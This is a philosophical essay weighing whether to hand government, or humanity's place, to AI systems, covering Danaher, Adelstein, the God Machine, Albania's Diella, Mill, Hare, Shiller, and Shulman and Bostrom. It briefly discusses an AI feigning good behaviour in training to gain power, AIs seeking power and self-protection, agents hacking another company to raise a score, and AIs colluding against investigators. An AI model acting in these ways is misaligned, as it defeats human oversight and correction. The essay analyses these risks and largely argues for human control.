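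Estlund's wise rulers could at least explain their decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher extends the worry to systems that can't, or whose explanations few people could follow. By "algocracy" he means government that relies on algorithms to collect data and make or shape decisions. He thinks legitimate government has to let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that algorithms may make both increasingly difficult. His argument applies even without a superintelligence, for example to a tax office that picks people to audit with a program its own staff can't interpret.

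Danaher considers keeping algorithms out of government, but expects their usefulness to make this difficult. He also considers ways to live with them, such as having people review their decisions or improving human minds to keep up. He doubts that any of these would fully solve the problem, and allows that the loss may be necessary to gain other things people want.

This matters for domination, because people can't easily challenge a decision when they don't know the reasons for it. The taxpayer who asks "Why me?" may get a score in reply. Still, people can sometimes challenge a decision without understanding the process behind it. A motorist can overturn a speeding fine by showing that the camera was faulty, even if she knows nothing about optics. A group of taxpayers could likewise show that the program keeps picking honest people in one district and overlooking fraud in another. This works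 only where people agree on what counts as an error. If an AI decided how to divide the budget between pensions and schools, a pensioner who disagreed couldn't point to a faulty reading and would need to argue with the AI's reasons.

### Adelstein's answers

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, gives three main answers to the worry that handing decisions to AIs would deprive people of their say. Each answer depends on assumptions that an opponent could reject.

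Adelstein first answers that human control might disenfranchise far more beings than AI control would, since most future minds may be digital. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the number literally. He thinks one of the best ways to hand over decisions is to give digital minds political rights, which he sees as an extension of the liberal tradition.

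This assumes that digital minds will exist, be sentient and have an interest in political power, though people who kept control might decide not to create them. It also treats two different arrangements as one. A single superintelligence that ruled everyone would dominate ordinary digital minds just as much as humans. If every digital mind had a vote instead, no single ruler would dominate, but at Bostrom's ratio humans would cast one vote in every quadrillion. Like any permanent minority, they would need firm constitutional rights. Elections would also need protection from fraud, since anyone who could copy a digital mind a billion times could win with the copies.

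Adelstein's second answer suggests a deal in which humans could keep unfettered control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they would give up little that they want. For Adelstein, distant resources matter far more, because almost all possible future welfare depends on them. He accepts that serious moral errors might continue in the solar system, and some would presumably involve farm animals.

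The deal depends on the AIs keeping to it. If they controlled everything beyond Neptune, humans would have no way to enforce it, and humans' control of the solar system would be a privilege in Pettit's sense. Luck quotes Pettit's image of a horse whose rider lets it go where it likes but still has the reins.

The third answer is that votes may matter only for the decisions they produce. Adelstein notes that we already leave most decisions to representatives, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks cancer researchers need input from people who know nothing about cancer. He adds that most voters know little about what they are voting on.

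Some of these examples support his view of voting better than others. Voters can dismiss a representative at the next election, so they keep more control than they would under a ruler they couldn't remove. Children are denied the vote only until they turn eighteen. Cancer research is the best example, but it works because nearly everyone shares the researchers' goal.

Some of Adelstein's proposals would do more to address the worry about domination. He thinks that if people hand over power early, they should ideally have a legal process for taking it back, similar to a constitutional convention. To stop any one group from using AI to seize power, governments could also require leading AIs from different companies to agree on a plan before anyone carried it out, while human and AI investigators looked for collusion.

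The legal process would protect freedom only if it worked even when the AIs didn't want to give up power. The requirement that different AIs agree is more promising, because it doesn't rely on any one of them being kind. It resembles the way constitutions make parliaments, courts and presidents check each other. But AIs that had learned from similar data might share blind spots, and if they colluded, less intelligent investigators might not notice.

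### The God Machine

A machine could hold power over everyone and still leave almost everyone alone. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson describe one in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine* (2012). Their fictional computer monitors the thoughts, desires and intentions of every human being. It doesn't intervene when people lie or cheat in small ways. But when someone intends to commit murder and is certain to act on it, the machine alters his mind so that he decides not to. He doesn't notice the intervention and believes he reconsidered on his own.

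Savulescu and Persson think such a machine would leave people with nearly all their freedom. People would lose only the freedom to succeed at doing something terrible, so those who never try would live exactly as before. They also argue that freedom is only one value among others, and that murder takes away all of the victim's freedom. They add that if people chose to connect themselves to the machine, it need not undermine their autonomy at all. Someone who fears his own temper could connect himself, just as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

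The machine could dominate everyone while interfering with very few people. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 458,000 victims of intentional homicide in 2021. If each had a different killer, a machine that prevented all of these deaths would interfere with about one person in 17,000 a year. But it could change anyone's mind about anything, so it would dominate all eight billion of us unless people could control how it used that power. A utilitarian would think mainly about the 458,000 lives saved.

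The bioethicist John Harris had already objected to Savulescu and Persson's earlier proposals for improving people's morals by biological means. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made Adam "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris thinks there is no virtue in doing what you must, so someone who can't fall deserves no credit for standing. The God Machine would take away the freedom to commit the gravest wrongs.

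Harris's claim is too strong. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases in which someone stands ready to make a person act in a certain way, but the person does so for his own reasons. He couldn't have done otherwise, yet he still seems responsible for what he did. In the same way, a woman who is tempted to poison her husband and resists on her own deserves credit, even though the machine would have stopped her.

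But she could never know that she had resisted by herself. Because the machine works without anyone noticing, she and everyone else who had reformed would have to wonder whether their reform was real. Harris could point to this as a loss even if Frankfurt is right about responsibility.

A more serious problem is that the machine could be wrong about which acts are gravely immoral. Suppose a government in the United States had built one in 1850, and it treated hiding an escaped slave as a grave injustice to the owner. The machine would have changed the mind of anyone about to hide a fugitive. No one would have gone to prison for helping slaves, so there would have been no trials to stir up public anger. The machine could also have changed the minds of people who wanted to protest against it.

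People can break ordinary laws and take the consequences, and societies have sometimes found out this way that a law was wrong. Pettit's view explains why a power that can rewrite its critics' objections is worse than one that merely ignores them. Utilitarians also have reason to worry, because an error in the machine might never be discovered. The voluntary version is much safer in this respect because people who hadn't connected themselves could still object, but it wouldn't prevent those people from committing murder.

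### Albania's AI minister

The closest a government has come so far to handing power to an AI is Albania's appointment of Diella. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website, and in September the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave it a cabinet post. Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025) reports that a presidential decree had authorised him to create a virtual ministry, and that Diella was to oversee public procurement, the contracts that the state awards to private companies. Corruption in these contracts has been one of the obstacles to Albania's bid to join the European Union. Rama promised tenders that were "100% free of corruption", but his government gave no details of human oversight, according to The Express Tribune (2025).

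His argument resembled Dietrich's claim that machines lack human vices. In a recorded speech to parliament, an avatar in traditional dress said it had no personal ambitions or interests.

A year later, ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that developed and runs Diella. They allege that officials there took bribes to rig tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. The agency's director was under house arrest. There was no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for corruption. But an official who can rig a tender by hand might also be able to rig the software that judges tenders, even if that software has no interests of its own.

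It was also unclear whether Diella had done anything as a minister. ABC Color cites an investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which couldn't establish what role Diella played in tenders. The head of the procurement agency said that the project was still in development and that officials had only just drafted its technical specifications. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) still said that Diella would evaluate tenders "eventually". The case therefore provides no evidence about whether an AI would award contracts more honestly than people do.

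The Diella case shows how a government can make power harder to challenge without giving any of it to a machine. Nobody has named a person who is legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who should answer for them. A company that loses a contract can accuse a human minister of taking a bribe and demand to see his bank account. If Diella rejected its bid, the company might not know whom to accuse. In Pettit's terms, the officials who control the software would have arbitrary power over the bidders, and the avatar would help to hide that power.

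Rama has since moved towards letting people check the procurement process. On 17 November 2026, he announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, for the Albanian broadcaster RTSH). He said that anyone with concerns would be able to go through the process by hand, and that it would not be "closed off on Diella's screen" (quoted in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*). The tasks have also become more modest. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that companies don't have to gather paperwork for every bid. Most of this is closer to advice and clerical work than to delegation. If losing bidders really can inspect every page, the new system may give them more control than they had under human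 officials.

### Would people vote for AI rule?

Rama was appealing to a distrust of politicians that is common well beyond Albania. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, 25% of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021, the university asked whether people would support replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, and 51% of Europeans said yes. Support was highest in Spain, at 66%, while in Britain 69% were against. Outside Europe, 75% of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60% of Americans were against.

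The two questions were different, so these figures don't show that support doubled in two years. Both surveys also came before ChatGPT, when few respondents had used anything like today's AI. Their answers probably reflect their views of parliaments more than their views of algorithms. Opinion is also influenced by things that have little to do with how well machines decide. Luck mentions that Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright found in 2023 that thinking about God made people more willing to accept AI in decision-making.

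But if a well-informed majority wanted algorithms in parliament, this would partly answer Estlund, because the algorithms' authority would come from the voters and not from their own wisdom. If voters could remove the algorithms after four years, they would have about as much control over them as over politicians. A vote to put a superintelligence in charge would be different, because nobody could be sure of holding another vote. The people who had voted against it would have to live under it anyway, and so would everyone born afterwards.

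## What reasons do utilitarians have to keep humans in charge?

Someone who doesn't care about dignity and thinks domination matters only for its effects might still oppose putting a superintelligence in charge, because a machine can make fewer errors than people and still leave everyone worse off.

### Mill's good despot

The utilitarian John Stuart Mill thought that even a perfectly good ruler would be bad for people. *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) attacks a common saying of his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if only we could be sure of a good despot. Mill grants that this despot would make good laws, appoint the best people and keep taxes light. He points out that this would take an "all-seeing" ruler who knew what every official in every district was doing, and he doubts that any human being could manage it in a 24-hour day. A powerful AI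 might manage it, but Mill then sets this difficulty aside, so his objection doesn't depend on it.

Even if the ruler succeeded, Mill says, he would be managing the affairs of "a mentally passive people". Few of us think hard about something unless our thinking might have a practical result. Under a despot, ordinary people's opinions about public affairs have no effect, so most people stop thinking about public affairs and turn to money and amusement. Their sympathies shrink too, because people come to care about things by working for them.

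Mill thought that taking part in public life had the opposite effect. An English shopkeeper who sat on a jury had to weigh interests that weren't his own, often alongside people more used to doing so. Mill called this a "school of public spirit". He even argued that a good despot does more harm in an advanced country than a bad one, because a mild ruler leaves people without the spirit to resist his successor. He thought Augustus had prepared the Romans for Tiberius in this way.

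Part of Mill's argument is that active citizens are useful, and they would be less useful in a country governed by a machine whose decisions were far better than ours. They would still be useful if the machine failed, because people who have lost the habit of governing can't easily take over. But Mill also thinks that activity is good for the citizens themselves, and that could be true however well the machine decides. A hedonistic utilitarian would need to know whether active citizens enjoy their lives more. Someone who thinks that using one's abilities is part of living well would consider passivity a loss even if passive citizens were content.

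Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and losing all say in public affairs, the harm Mill points to, lowers each one's welfare by 0.1 units a year. That is a hundredth of the harm of one wrong hospital discharge, but it adds up to 1,000,000 units a year across the country. A machine government might still easily make up for this large loss if it prevented a war or ended factory farming.

Mill's evidence is also poor. Much of it is generalisation about national character, including the claim that "Orientals" are the most envious people in the world. Most citizens of today's democracies also do very little governing. A reader commenting on Adelstein's essay in Forethought's newsletter observed that the great majority already have no real political power, and suggested that they might live more freely under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius". If an AI took over ministers' decisions but left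 juries and town councils alone, most people would lose little of what Mill valued.

People can also use their minds without being the best at something. Millions still play chess, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Mill would probably answer that chess is the kind of amusement that a despot's subjects retreat to. Adelstein's proposed deal, in which humans keep control of the solar system, is a better reply to him, because people would still have laws to make and budgets to argue over. Mill accepted that a despot who let people run their own affairs would remove many of the evils of despotism, though the people could never forget that he might take their liberty back.

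The argument also counts against some kinds of AI advice, because a minister who approves whatever an AI recommends gets no more mental exercise than one whom an AI has replaced. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Risks of Too Much AI*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn worries that people will accept a chatbot's fluent answers without much thought and lose their ability to think critically, though this is an opinion and not a finding.

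### One fault in every hospital

In the hospital example, the machine makes 300 errors a year and the doctors make 500, so the machine prevents 2,000 units of suffering. Now suppose that every hospital in the group runs the same program, and that an update makes it misread a blood test. Before anyone notices, it sends home 1,000 patients who each suffer 1,000 units of harm, as in the disasters described earlier. The fault costs 1,000,000 units. If the chance of such a fault in any year is q, the expected gain from using the machine is

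2,000 − 1,000,000 × q

This falls to zero when q is 0.2%, or one fault in 500 years on average.

The hospitals would struggle to find out whether the true risk was above or below that figure. A machine with a yearly risk of 0.2% has a 98% chance of running for ten years without a fault, so they would learn almost nothing from ten good years. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.2%, they would need about 1,500 years without a fault. They could not gather equivalent evidence by running the program in 150 hospital groups for ten years, because all the groups would share the software and any fault in it.

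For a utilitarian, 30,000 errors at once are no worse in themselves than 300 errors a year for a century. But a short trial will probably miss the year with 30,000 errors, so the error rate the hospitals measure will be too low. Harm can also grow faster than the number of errors. If 30,000 patients need to return to hospital in the same week, many won't find a bed.

Doctors share errors too. For decades, until around 1990, doctors in many countries told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which greatly increased the risk of cot death. So q should measure only the additional risk from the machine. There is some reason to expect copies of a program to share more errors than doctors do, because they vary less. In a Lawfare podcast interview about his book *Imperfect Oracle*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein discussed how AI can remove "noise", the unwanted variation between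 people who judge similar cases. Removing noise usually reduces errors, but the same variation means that when one doctor misreads a test, another may get it right.

The hospitals could reduce the danger by buying programs from different makers, or by trying each update in a tenth of their wards first. If the trial always caught the fault before it spread, the loss would fall to 100,000 units, and the machine would be worth using as long as the yearly chance of a fault stayed below 2%. A single AI that runs a whole country gives people fewer chances to catch a fault while it is still small.

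### Being able to stop

The hospitals may also be wrong about the machine in general. Suppose that, after all their tests, they think there is a 90% chance that it will save 2,000 units every year and a 10% chance that it will cost 30,000 units every year. They are planning for ten years. If they can't change their minds, the expected gain is

0.9 × 20,000 − 0.1 × 300,000 = −12,000

If they can go back to doctors after one bad year, it is

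0.9 × 20,000 − 0.1 × 30,000 = 15,000

Being able to stop using the machine is worth 27,000 units, enough to justify a bet that would otherwise be bad. The first year alone has an expected loss of 1,200 units, but it is worthwhile because the hospitals learn which kind of machine they have.

They could take six years to withdraw a bad machine and still break even. If they tried to withdraw it after one year, the plan would be worthwhile as long as the attempt had more than about a 44% chance of success.

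But they have to notice that something is wrong, and they need doctors who can still do the job. Noticing is easy here, because a loss of 30,000 units is equivalent to 3,000 extra wrong discharges, whereas a bad constitution might look good for twenty years. Reserving a tenth of the decisions for doctors would keep them in practice. In the earlier example, this lost 200 units a year, or 2,000 over ten years, which is small compared with an option worth 27,000.

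The option to stop becomes less valuable as evidence improves. If the hospitals were 99% sure that the machine was good, permanent delegation would gain 16,800 units and reversible delegation 19,500, so the option would be worth only 2,700. Permanent delegation is better than keeping the doctors once confidence rises above about 94%, but that threshold depends on how bad failure would be. If a bad machine could end civilisation, even a very small doubt might justify keeping the ability to stop it.

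Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that human control can be irreversible too. He points out that people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't see why giving AIs power that might pass back to humans should be riskier than leaving humans with power that might pass to AIs. He adds that AI models, when asked, seem more concerned about lock-in than most people, but their answers are weak evidence of how they would use power.

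If people keep power, they can choose to hand it to AIs later, but once AIs have it, people can get it back only if the AIs let them. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking compared humans controlling a superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors".

Still, Adelstein is right that people can lose the option to delegate by waiting. A dictator might use AI to stay in power permanently, and then nobody else could decide whether to delegate. Even if that never happens, each year without a good machine means another 2,000 units of suffering.

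People might also take power back for bad reasons, perhaps because the AIs had banned meat. Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, discussed whether we should make the decision irreversible, or "tie ourselves to the mast". In the hospital example, this would be a mistake even if people always abandoned the machine after a year, whether it was good or bad. They would then expect to lose 1,200 units, compared with 12,000 if they could never abandon it. Making the decision irreversible makes more sense when we are already nearly certain that the machine is good.

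### Judging a better philosopher

Adelstein also wants AIs to answer moral questions where nobody can count mistakes the way the hospitals can count wrong discharges. He puts the odds at about 60% that someone could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers. The builders would still have to succeed, and then people would have to recognise which AI had succeeded. If each of those two steps had an even chance, the overall chance would be 15%.

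Bentham's Bulldog argues in a follow-up essay that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they have receded beyond the edge of the visible universe. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, not for doing philosophy, yet we can do some philosophy. Developers who aimed directly at philosophical ability might therefore do better than evolution did. He also expects AIs to make progress quickly because philosophy needs few experiments, and they could help invent better ways of training and testing one another.

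A reader of Forethought's newsletter disputed the example of the stars. We believe in stars we can't see because physicists have built a precise theory from many observations, and the theory explains why we can't see them. The reader thinks ethics also advances through contact with the world, so an AI wouldn't get very far by thinking alone.

This is probably right about much of what utilitarians want to know, such as which animals feel pain and which policies make people happier. Researchers can test an AI's answers to some of those questions. But no observation will show how much happiness makes up for an hour of agony, or whether it is good to create extra happy people. An AI in charge of the future would still have to act on some answer to these questions.

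Adelstein's plan, in which philosophers grade AIs and those AIs grade their successors, assumes that we can recognise philosophy that is better than we can write. The same reader said that this was "not at all obvious". Moorhouse's doubts about the grading are understandable, because small errors compound. If each generation had a 95% chance of grading the next one soundly, the chance that the first ten all did so would be only about 60%.

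On Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse and Adelstein also discussed whether people could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than any human, and whether graders who marked down "weird" answers might lock in mediocre ones. The second problem is especially awkward for Adelstein because he expects the right moral view to seem bizarre to us. But if graders stopped marking down weird answers, they would lose one of their few ways to notice that an AI's reasoning had gone wrong.

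Expert work is easier to check in mathematics than in philosophy. A mediocre mathematician can check a brilliant one's proof line by line without being able to invent it. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* calls philosophy "the opposite of math" because a proof can settle any mathematical debate, while philosophers go on exchanging arguments and counterarguments. Adelstein admits that an ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian. If so, two AIs could both be rated excellent philosophers and still give opposite orders.

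An AI that reflects on morality might also decide that utilitarianism is false. Adelstein thinks that we should follow such an AI if we have good reason to trust it. If you would refuse a drink once you knew it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now, and he thinks you also already have a reason to give up values that you would abandon after enough reflection. When one reader asked an AI to criticise Adelstein's essay, the AI objected, in a reply the reader posted, that learning about the poison doesn't change your ultimate aim of staying alive, whereas moral reflection might change your ultimate aims. A utilitarian who doubts utilitarianism could welcome such a change, but she would have to trust the AI's reasoning even when she thought its conclusion was wrong.

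Carl Shulman's plan is to pick the AI that reasons best where answers can be checked and trust it on ethics, so that people don't have to grade philosophy. One reader objected that we should also ask whether the AI's philosophical principles are plausible in themselves. A reply conceded that testers should add philosophical questions whose answers they are already sure of. This would catch an AI that approved of torture for fun, but it wouldn't help much with the questions people want answered. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, raises the possibility that AIs' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If so, Shulman's tests could give people unwarranted confidence in an AI.

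If there are no moral truths to find, Adelstein would have the AI act for an imaginary parliament that represents the views people would reach after ideal reflection. If half of them would become total utilitarians, total utilitarians would get half the seats. One reader doubted that anyone has the necessary data, because people keep telling him why he voted for Brexit and getting it wrong. Another suggested a census of values. A census might capture the values people have now, but the AI would have to predict the values they would have after reflection, and nobody could check its predictions.

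Adelstein's final defence is that AIs don't need to find the truth to make better decisions than human leaders, who seldom think about moral philosophy. A careful AI in charge would probably avoid some terrible mistakes. But a careful AI adviser could point out many of the same mistakes, and people could follow its advice without believing it was wiser than they are, because they could judge its arguments one at a time.

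### Who holds the keys?

Adelstein agrees that handing the world to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad. He sees this as a reason to wait rather than an objection in principle, since in 500 years "we'll either know if we've solved alignment or be dead". A superintelligence that was able and willing to kill or disempower everyone would have done so by then. In the meantime, people could hand over more decisions as they became more confident.

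Handing over power gradually makes sense, but people's survival is poor evidence of an AI's aims before the handover, when they most need such evidence. An AI with bad aims could be behaving well then, as in training, only to get power. Survival becomes strong evidence only after the AI has been able to harm everyone for some time, when it is too late to refuse it power.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are less hopeful about alignment. They argue that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours, and that they will tend to seek power and protect themselves because doing so helps with almost any goal. They also think that existing alignment techniques have an uninspiring record. The hacking agents described earlier, which broke into another company just to improve their score, would fit this pattern. A better record would weaken this last argument, and could weaken the other two if it included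 tests in which AIs had real opportunities to seize power.

Misalignment would also be harder to detect in an AI that was meant to make its own moral judgments. A reader asked why an AI aligned with human values would accept a morality that contradicts them. Adelstein can answer that an AI's makers might intend it to pursue whatever is truly good, and then it would be aligned even when it disagreed with them. But its disagreement would no longer be a clear sign of misalignment. If it refused an order to open a new factory farm, its makers wouldn't know whether it had understood their intentions better than they had or had acquired aims of its own.

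Even an AI that does exactly what its makers want may be dangerous, depending on who its makers are. Adelstein suggests banning AIs that serve one group's narrow interests from gaining too much power. An international project could build the most powerful AIs, or governments could restrict who may build them, much as they stop private companies from making nuclear bombs. These measures would help only if governments enforced them against their own companies and armies, which would have the most to gain from cheating.

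One reader thought that no such scheme would be safe, because the companies or states that own AIs "have the keys to their minds". A company could build a wise AI, wait until people had put it in charge of the courts and ministries, and then change its aims. Adelstein replied that AIs controlled by huge companies presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they aren't the AIs he wants in charge. This reply keeps his claim consistent but gives people little protection, because an AI could be virtuous when they hand over power and corrupt a year later.

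The reader added that, given enough time, the chance of such a takeover would approach 100%. That depends on whether the risk falls. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of a takeover within a century is 63%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance stays below 2% forever.

Better evidence about the machine's judgement wouldn't reduce the risk that someone takes control of it, and could increase that risk. The better the machine governs, the more decisions people will give it, and the more anyone could gain by controlling it. A utilitarian who wanted to reduce the risk would limit who can change the software, for example by requiring several rival governments to approve every change.

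### A rule of human control

Most of the numbers in these arguments are guesses, often made by people with something to gain. A utilitarian might therefore support a general rule that humans stay in control, rather than judge each proposed machine separately. Suppose a government is offered many machines, some of which would save 2,000 units a year while the others would lose 30,000. The government can't tell which are which and can't withdraw a machine once it has installed it. If more than one in sixteen is harmful, the government does best to refuse them all.

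A rule utilitarian would support a standing rule of refusal. The usual objection is that the rule's only purpose is to reduce suffering, so it makes no sense to follow it when you know that breaking it would do more good.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had an answer that doesn't require giving up on consequences. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned, such as not stealing. At the critical level, they work out what would be best, and use this thinking to choose which principles to live by.

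Hare later imagined a decision-maker of each kind. As *Philosophers* explains, his "archangel" thinks critically and has no bias towards himself or his friends, while his "prole" has every human weakness and can't think critically at all. Real people need to think in both ways but aren't very good at thinking like the archangel. So a utilitarian might support an absolute ban on torture, even after imagining cases where torture would save lives, because officials who were free to look for such cases would far too often believe they had found one.

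The same reasoning supports human control. A minister who is impressed by a new AI, and afraid that a rival country will adopt it first, is in a bad position to judge whether this is the rare case where permanent delegation is best. If the AI is very persuasive, its success in persuading him is weak evidence that it is right.

Adelstein could reply that his AI would be an archangel, so it wouldn't need a prole's rules. But people with ordinary human weaknesses would have to decide whether it was one before they handed over power.

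But Hare's theory doesn't support keeping the rule forever. According to Wikipedia's *Two-level utilitarianism*, he thought people should turn to critical thinking when their principles conflict, or when a case is so unusual that they doubt whether the principles fit it. A machine that had governed several cities better than people for thirty years would surely be unusual enough. The article also mentions the objection that two-level utilitarianism weakens people's commitment to their principles. A minister who knows that the rule is only a useful device may drop it when it gets in his way.

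One solution is to agree on the exceptions in advance, before anyone has a particular machine to sell. The rule might let a machine take over a type of decision if people can measure its mistakes and can still go back to making the decisions themselves. People wouldn't have to approve each turn of a driverless car's wheel, and the hospitals could use their discharge program as long as they kept enough doctors in practice. But the rule would forbid giving a superintelligence control of the courts and the army, even if it had an excellent record in smaller jobs, unless people could take that control back without its consent.

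## Does the same reasoning favour replacing humans altogether?

If a machine government did everything Adelstein hopes for, and people kept the power to dismiss it, it would still be governing for their sake. The argument for delegation therefore gives it no reason to replace them. A utilitarian needs three more premises to conclude that AI should replace humans altogether.

For the same reasoning to favour replacing humans, the machines must be sentient. A discharge program can do its job without feeling anything, but replacing eight billion people with machines that felt nothing would eliminate all those people's happiness and create none in its place. The machines must also live better than people do, or equally well on fewer resources. And the happiness of beings who don't exist yet must be able to make up for the absence of the humans who would otherwise have lived.

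None of these premises is about good judgement. On these premises, a blissful machine with poor judgement would be a better replacement for humanity than a wise one that felt nothing, even though it would make terrible decisions in government.

### Shiller's argument

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), concludes that we should engineer our own extinction once we can design artificial creatures that would live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently. Dietrich had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, so that they can be conscious, fall in love and write novels. He also assumes that leaving out human failings, such as cruelty, bias and ageing, will be comparatively easy.

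He then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which says that if we can greatly improve the welfare of future generations with a comparatively small sacrifice of our own, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are.

The last clause deals with a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two they will have changed who exists. If we burn all the coal, the people who suffer from the heat in 2200 will exist only because we burned it. As long as their lives are worth living, we won't have made them worse off. Most people still think burning it would be wrong, so they must believe we shouldn't leave future generations with much worse lives, whoever those generations turn out to be.

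Shiller argues that anyone who thinks we have a reason not to give future generations worse lives should also accept a reason to give them better ones. When our choice determines who exists, we can't raise or lower any particular person's welfare. We can only choose between one group with better lives and another with worse ones, so avoiding the worse lives means choosing the better ones. He adds that nearly every long-term policy harms the future in some way, and we could hardly adopt any of them if their benefits didn't count.

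The land, energy and materials that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives, so our children should be artificial.

Shiller's point about long-term policies shows only that benefits to the future have some weight, though perhaps less than harms. His other reason is stronger, and it doesn't require the controversial claim that we should create as many happy beings as possible. If some generation is going to follow ours anyway, he only has to say that a happier one would be better. But he does need that claim when he argues that artificial creatures would make the Earth's resources go further, if this means that there could be more of them.

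He says that nobody should force the proposal on others and that nobody should kill themselves. Each generation could instead be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this or whether it is only "the good and decent thing", and he allows that people may have a right to have natural children anyway. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also remove all animal life from Earth, because animals in the wild suffer so much.

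The principle applies only if the harm to us is comparatively small, and it might not be. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless to them if they knew nobody would come after them. Shiller can reply that somebody would come after them. That would comfort people who saw the machines as their heirs, but few people do now. But if the benefits lasted for millions of years, almost any harm to the last few generations would be comparatively small.

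### Imperfection, improvement and variety

One of the three objections Shiller answers is that human flaws give life its depth. He grants that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, but thinks it very unlikely that we happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. If artificial creatures would benefit from dying, or from failing at romance, their designers could arrange it.

Others would rather improve people than replace them. Shiller thinks it will be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed to be repaired, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. But he may be too pessimistic about repairs. Anyone who knew enough about minds to build a conscious one that was free of cruelty would probably know a lot more about how to repair ours.

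The last objection is that humans add to the world's variety, as pandas do. Shiller replies that designers could create a far more varied population than ours, and that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities. This is a significant concession, because humanity wouldn't be extinct if a few thousand people remained.

He accepts that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious, but warns that this doubt doesn't answer the moral question. Someone who objects to replacement only because they believe machines feel nothing would have to drop the objection if scientists discovered that machines do feel.

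### Super-beneficiaries

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", which gains so much more from every sacrifice than others lose that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, 2020) argues that engineers may one day be able to build such beings. It calls them "super-beneficiaries", meaning beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. It distinguishes them from "super-patients", whose higher moral status would make their interests count for more than ours, even if those interests were no stronger.

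"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes many ways in which a digital mind could be a super-beneficiary. It might think thousands of times faster than a human, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. It might also feel more intense pleasure. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating matters nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. This would explain why, in Singer's view, the worst pain is further from neutral than the greatest bliss. Engineers could remove this imbalance when they design digital minds.

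Preference utilitarians face a stranger possibility. Someone could create a trillion minds that each wanted only for a certain red button to have been pressed at least once, and then satisfy them all by pressing it. Some philosophers would refuse to count such a silly preference. Others might conclude that welfare is more than getting what you want.

Shulman and Bostrom also see no reason to expect human-sized minds to produce the most welfare for the resources they use. If welfare rises more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the most efficient population is a huge number of tiny minds, and if it rises faster, a few giant ones. In either case, the same reasoning would favour replacing Shiller's artificial lovers and novelists too.

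Digital minds may also need much less energy than humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. Suppose a month of digital life is as good as a month of human life if the digital mind is sentient, and has no value if it isn't. A total utilitarian who maximises expected welfare should then prefer the digital minds if the chance that they are sentient is above 1 in 120, or about 0.8%. If that chance were 1%, she would choose a future with a 99% chance of containing nobody.

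She can avoid this by waiting. If the future could last for millions of years, spending a few centuries finding out whether digital minds are sentient would use up very little of that time. Extinction would also be a far worse mistake to be stuck with than a bad discharge program. And the minds might be sentient but miserable.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the paper does not distinguish between two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One super-beneficiary might gain more from a loaf of bread than any human could, while a million ordinary digital minds might gain more only because there are a million of them. Total utilitarians treat these cases alike, but someone who compares individuals' claims one at a time might give the bread to the single mind that needs it most, regardless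 of how many others would benefit.

### Sharing with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already existed, simple utilitarianism would require us to give them all our resources and "let humanity perish" once we were no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and they think digital minds would also create problems for other moral views. For example, if a government paid everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds that copied themselves had the same right to it, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live on.

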